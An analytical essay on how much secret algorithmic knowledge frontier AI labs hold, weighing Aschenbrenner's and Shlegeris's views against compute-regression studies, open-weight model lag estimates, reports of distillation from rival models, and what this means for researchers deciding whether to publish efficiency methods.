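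### Two views of what the leaders know

In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that basically all progress in frontier algorithms now happens inside the labs, that the labs have stopped publishing it, and that "academia is surprisingly irrelevant". He expected private methods to give a few American labs an advantage equivalent to having 10 or 100 times as much compute, unless the methods leaked. A good general argument for his view is that a lab's staff can read every outside paper but outsiders can't read the lab's internal notes, so the lab should know more than any outside group.

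Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, takes nearly the opposite view. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, he doubts that AI companies have "that much secret sauce". He points out that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less compute and worse data. He guesses that access to one company's private information would help him about as much as seeing semi-public information from 2.5 months in the future. Company staff he asked gave similar answers. His estimate covers everything useful for making AI go well, including unreleased models and safety work, and he thinks algorithms and architecture have historically been the least important part.

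Shlegeris does name some secrets. He says that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them, and that OpenAI kept quiet about reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning. He gives no source for the Chinchilla claim, but he regularly talks to company staff. If he is right, two of DeepMind's main rivals learned very little from the most important scaling result of 2022.

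Both views could be largely true. Aschenbrenner assumed that better algorithms make training about 3.2 times as efficient each year. At that rate, if the leading labs had every improvement six months before it was published, their training would be about 1.8 times as efficient as training with published methods. With a head start of 2.5 months, it would be about 1.3 times as efficient. The labs could therefore already have almost every idea in next month's papers and still get most of their lead from compute. A tenfold advantage from algorithms would take a head start of two years, and a hundredfold advantage would take four.

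### Six famous examples are not a sample

Rotary embeddings, FlashAttention, LoRA, DPO, latent attention and GRPO are the standard examples because they appear to have passed from outside groups to leading labs, so they aren't a random sample of the useful ideas of their time. An outside idea that a lab had already been using for a year would rarely become famous as an outside contribution. Counting the well-known cases therefore can't show how many outside ideas the labs already had.

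Suppose, purely for illustration, that 50 useful ideas appear each year, or 150 in the roughly three years between the papers on rotary embeddings and latent attention. If the leading labs adopted six of these from outside and already held the rest, they already held 144, or 96%.

The same six cases are also consistent with the labs holding a much smaller share of useful ideas. If nine more inflows went unnoticed for every famous one, there were 60 in all, and the labs held 60% of the ideas. If only ten useful ideas appeared each year, the six famous inflows alone would reduce the labs' share to 80%. Nobody knows how many useful ideas appear in a year or how many inflows go unnoticed, and outsiders have little chance of noticing them in closed models. Some of the six may not belong in the count. For example, no leading lab has said that it uses latent attention.

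The answer also depends on whether "the labs" means all of them together or each one separately. Suppose there are four leading labs and each independently holds 60% of useful ideas before publication. The chance that at least one of them holds a given idea is 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%. The chance that all four hold it is 0.6⁴, or about 13%, so at least one lab would learn something from publication in 87% of cases. Real labs are not independent, because staff move between them and talk to each other, which brings the two figures closer together. Still, the leading labs could collectively know nearly all useful ideas while most papers contain something new to at least one of them.

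The cases refute the claim that leading labs hold every useful idea, because one good counterexample is enough, even if people chose it for being striking. FlashAttention is such a counterexample. Two Google researchers had already solved the memory problem but had not seen the speed-up on graphics chips, which they later credited to the Stanford group. Google's memo on LoRA suggests that a lab can also fail by making too little use of a method it knows.

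However, Aschenbrenner's claim was about a recent period, and he did not say that labs hold every useful idea. He wrote that until a couple of years earlier "everything was published", including many details of how to train efficiently. All six techniques came out before his essay, four of them at least a year before, so they are poor evidence about the period he was describing, when the labs had stopped publishing and could have built up a private stock of ideas. Muon, which came out after the essay, might be a better test, but no leading lab has disclosed whether it uses it.

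### Does compute explain the lead?

If private methods gave a company a large advantage, its models should do better than other developers' models with the same training compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for this advantage in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score y on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, corrected it for guessing, and fitted

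ln[y / (1 − y)] = a + b log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model.

C is training compute, calculated as six operations per parameter per token. The *period* term takes one of three values depending on the model's release date and represents progress that all developers share. The *developer* term is the same for all of a company's models and represents its proprietary advantage. The *model* term is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

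Mertens and colleagues converted these terms into compute. They estimated b at 0.789, so a term of size t changes the score as much as multiplying compute by 10^(t/0.789). The term for the latest period was 0.692, which gives a factor of about 7.5. A typical developer in early 2025 therefore needed about 7.5 times less compute than in early 2023 to reach the same score.

Their best-known result is that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. It comes from breaking down the scores of Llama 2 70B (30.2%) and GPT-4.5 (84.6%), the top-scoring models in the first and last periods. These scores differ by 2.5 on the equation's logarithmic scale.

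| Source of the difference | Contribution |
|---|---|
| About 5,000 times as much compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| OpenAI's developer term minus Meta's | +0.3 |
| Difference between the two model terms | −1.3 |

Compute accounts for more than the whole gap. The negative entry means that GPT-4.5 did worse for its size, relative to OpenAI's other models, than Llama 2 did relative to Meta's.

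The 80–90% figure is narrower than it sounds. Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounted for 32% of the variation among models in the full set and 45% among those from major developers. Differences between developers accounted for 14–34%, depending on which models were included. Secret sauce therefore looks small compared with the effect of a 5,000-fold increase in compute, but not compared with the differences between models of similar size.

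OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's compute, so the study relies on an outside estimate. Even a tenfold overestimate would not overturn the result, because compute would still contribute about 2.1 of the 2.5. The researchers also found the same broad pattern when they left out the proprietary models with estimated compute.

### Why shared secrets can escape the method

A secret that all the leading labs share is much harder to detect than one that a single company holds. Suppose that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all learned a private method in 2024 that was worth ten times as much compute, and that each also used 100 times as much compute as before. Their effective compute would rise 1,000-fold, but the researchers would have data only on the 100-fold increase. The developer terms can't account for the remaining tenfold gain because they don't change over time. The period term reflects the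 average developer, and most of the 809 models came from developers without the secret. Some of the secret's benefit would therefore appear to come from compute, because the models with the secret would also be the largest.

A secret that the leading labs had held throughout would be reflected in their developer terms, but Mertens and colleagues could not measure those terms well. OpenAI's was 0.805, which implies that it used compute about ten times as efficiently as small developers did. But the standard error was 0.692, so the 95% range runs from about 0.2 to 550 times, which is consistent with OpenAI having no secrets or enormously valuable ones. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI were about as imprecise. An advantage shared by all major developers would have canceled out when the researchers compared those developers only with each other.

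Shlegeris thinks that frontier companies share few secrets unknown to the public. If his account is right, the Chinchilla scaling laws were one, because three leading labs knew them by early 2022 and no one else did.

Mertens and colleagues use "secret sauce" to cover good datasets, engineering skill and *teacher models* (larger models whose output a developer uses for training) as well as unpublished algorithms. The two highest developer terms in the study belong to NVIDIA and Microsoft, at about 61 times the efficiency of small developers, though neither company was a leading lab in language models. For example, NVIDIA made Minitron 4B by compressing a larger model, and the compute listed for Minitron seems to leave out the compute used to train that model. The listed amount is enough to train four billion parameters on only about 100 billion tokens, which is very little for a model of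 that kind.

The researchers also excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. This was sensible for their method, but it removed the clearest recent case of a leading lab having a very valuable private idea. With the ten included, compute mattered less at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

The study is good evidence that no developer reached the top on clever methods alone. It doesn't establish how many secret ideas the leading labs have in common, and it's even weaker evidence of how often they learn something new from outside papers.

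### How far behind are open-weight models?

Shlegeris argues mainly from how closely open models follow closed ones. If the leading labs had many valuable secrets, developers without them should be far behind. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models were four months behind on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The average lag rose to six months if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than the closed model's.

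Other tests give longer lags.

- CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model seemed only about two months behind.
- *How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks. It puts the lag at 4–6 months on public ones and 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. The lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.
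- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6–7 months in cyber capabilities, from October 2026, and about seven months in visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

The difference between public and private tests suggests that open-weight developers aim more directly at public benchmarks, so the four-month figure is probably too low. Leading labs also hold back some of their best models, which Epoch AI can't score. Other errors can make open models look further behind than they are. People who run private benchmarks often use outside hosting services for open models, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. Interconnects adds that both CAISI and Epoch AI use simple set-ups for coding tests, not the software that developers train their models to work with.

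Practical use may also be changing faster than the averages. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) says that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic earns revenue from, whereas nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work.

### Copying a model without learning its methods

Even a perfectly measured lag would not measure secret knowledge, because a developer can copy some of a model's abilities without learning how its maker produced them. In what is now called *distillation*, a developer trains its own model on the output of a stronger one. In DeepSeek's experiments, large-scale reinforcement learning brought Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 47.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics test, while a version trained on R1's output scored 72.6%, according to figures that Epoch AI cites. The training data for the second version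 came to only about four billion tokens, and using it required no knowledge of how DeepSeek trained R1.

Leading labs say that competitors copy from their models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs. Anthropic has an interest in making this accusation, since it supports export controls on chips and argues that copying makes the controls look less effective than they are. But it gives specific numbers for each company and says that it identified all three through IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. It also says that it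 used the metadata to trace the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers at the company.

Anthropic's numbers alone don't show that copying explains the rivals' progress. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges, an amount Nathan Lambert calls negligible for a model of DeepSeek's size in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained 150–400 billion tokens, enough to improve their later training meaningfully. He also warns that output from some teacher models unexpectedly makes the student model worse, so using it well is itself a research problem.

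*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the start-up Zyphra, argues that people overrate copying, mainly because the largest gains now come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where a model has to learn from its own attempts. Another model's answers can give it a better start but can't replace this training. R1-Zero supports this, because DeepSeek trained it without any worked solutions, although its base model's training data included web pages with text from OpenAI's models.

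Compute distorts the lag in the opposite direction, because a developer with a tenth of the compute would fall behind even if it knew every method the leaders use. Epoch AI's estimates suggest this effect could be large. On its Capabilities Index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148.2, and GPT-5, released nearly six months earlier, scored 150.0. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi's training used about an eleventh of GPT-5's compute, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Moonshot had very good methods, gained a lot from other companies' models, or both.

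A rough formula puts these effects together. Let E be the total gap between leader and follower, expressed as a factor of compute. Let C be the leader's actual compute advantage, A the advantage from ideas the follower lacks, and D the follower's gain from copying. Then

E = C × A / D, so A = E × D / C.

Aschenbrenner thought algorithms and compute contributed about equally to progress. At his rate, the two together produce roughly a tenfold effective gain each year. A four-month lag then gives E ≈ 2.2, and an eight-month lag gives E ≈ 4.6. The table shows A for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute.

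| Gain from copying (D) | A with a 4-month lag | A with an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

A value below 1 means the follower used its compute better than the leader did. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that copying is worth several times as much compute, which would leave the leaders with a modest advantage in methods or none. For the leaders to have the tenfold advantage that Aschenbrenner predicted, copying would have to be worth about 46 times as much compute at four months and 22 times at eight, which seems unlikely across a broad range of tasks.

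These numbers are only illustrative. If the compute gap were threefold instead of tenfold, every value of A in the table would more than triple. If progress has sped up since 2024, the same lag in months means a larger gap. Shlegeris notes that copying makes the followers' methods look closer to the leaders' than they are, so he doesn't treat the lag as a direct measure of secrets.

A could also be small because secrets existed and leaked. Aschenbrenner complained that people discussed them at parties in San Francisco. In that case the leading labs had the ideas first and would still have learned nothing from an outside paper.

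### Efficiency methods, paradigms, data and know-how

Part of the disagreement comes from treating all ideas as alike. Most of the six techniques are *efficiency methods*, which do a familiar job with less computation, memory or equipment. Rotary embeddings are a partial exception because they also improve quality, but they too replace only one part of an existing design.

*Training paradigms* change what developers try to do. Two examples are pre-training a large Transformer on internet text and rewarding a model for long chains of reasoning. Both came from Google and OpenAI, and none of the six outside techniques is a paradigm in this sense. Aschenbrenner's warning was mainly about paradigms, since he wanted the labs to protect their work on reinforcement learning, self-play and synthetic data. Shlegeris's doubts about algorithms and architecture apply most strongly to ordinary design changes,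 and he lists reasoning as an exception.

The history of o1 partly supports both views. Shlegeris dates OpenAI's Q*, an early version of this work, to November 2023 at the latest, so OpenAI kept a major paradigm private for at least ten months. But DeepSeek had an open-weight equivalent about four months after OpenAI released o1, and Mark Chen of OpenAI said DeepSeek had found core ideas independently. Aschenbrenner had expected Chinese developers to be stuck without the labs' breakthroughs. A paradigm may be especially hard to keep secret after a product is released, because everyone can then see that the approach works. In an example from Epoch AI, academics came fairly close to DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. Their system scored 80.3% on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%.

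Data is different again because some of it can't come from a paper. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* describes how Western labs pay Scale, Surge and Mercor to have experts in medicine, finance and other fields solve tasks and write out their reasoning. A university can publish better ways to select or mix such data, but not the data the labs have bought. Outsiders have contributed ideas about data, including annealing on high-quality text and delta learning.

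*Know-how* covers what people learn from running the system. The Zyphra post lists the real difficulties of reinforcement learning as building varied training problems that a model can't cheat on, and dealing with unreliable checkers and with answers that a slightly older version of the model wrote. Papers discuss all of these, but a lab with years of failed runs knows much more than it could easily write down, and an outside group without that experience has little to teach it.

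Among documented cases, outside contributions cluster in efficiency methods, plausibly because small groups can test such methods with little compute and prove some of them by algebra. But efficiency methods also leave the clearest traces. Anyone can find rotary embeddings in a model's weights, and a chip library lists the attention programs it contains. If OpenAI had taken a rule for filtering web pages from a university paper, nobody outside the company could tell. The record is therefore much better evidence that outsiders supply useful efficiency methods than that they supply little else.

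### What an author can infer before publishing

Someone deciding whether to publish a method can best judge from the method itself whether leading labs already have it, because the overall share of ideas they hold is unknown. A lab is more likely to have a method that solves a problem which becomes severe only at large scale, since it will have met that problem first. For example, every leading lab had to find some way around the full table of attention scores to handle long texts. A lab is less likely to have a method that removes a difficulty it has already worked to overcome. OpenAI could run PPO well, so its staff had little reason to look for DPO.

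A rough calculation can also show which uncertainties matter. The expected gain to one lab is approximately

(chance that the lab lacks the method) × (chance that it works there) × (progress it is worth).

Suppose a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient, which is worth about a month at recent rates of progress, and there is a 50% chance that a given lab lacks it. Few published changes to the Transformer survive independent tests, so the chance that an average one works might be 10%. The expected gain is 0.5 × 0.1 × 30 days, or 1.5 days. If the paper includes large, careful experiments that raise the chance that the method works to 80%, the expected gain is 12 days. In this example, the quality of the evidence matters more than any plausible disagreement about what the labs know. A researcher who worries about speeding up the leaders might therefore think harder before publishing a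 convincing large-scale test than before publishing the idea alone.

The effect also lasts only until somebody else would have published the same thing. Google's SLiC-HF appeared in the same month as DPO, and Cohere's work on training without a critic appeared in the same month as GRPO. In these cases, withholding one paper would have delayed a usable method very little, though it might have delayed the best version longer. People remember close races more readily than ideas that had no rival, so these examples probably make rediscovery look faster than it usually is.

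Most of the risk may lie in the rare paper that opens a new paradigm. The gain from such a paper could be many months, and the six techniques provide almost no guidance about it. An author with such an idea shouldn't assume that the leading labs already have it. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies knew about reinforcement learning with chains of thought. If that is true, a leading lab misjudged its closest competitors, and a university researcher knows far less about those companies than OpenAI did.
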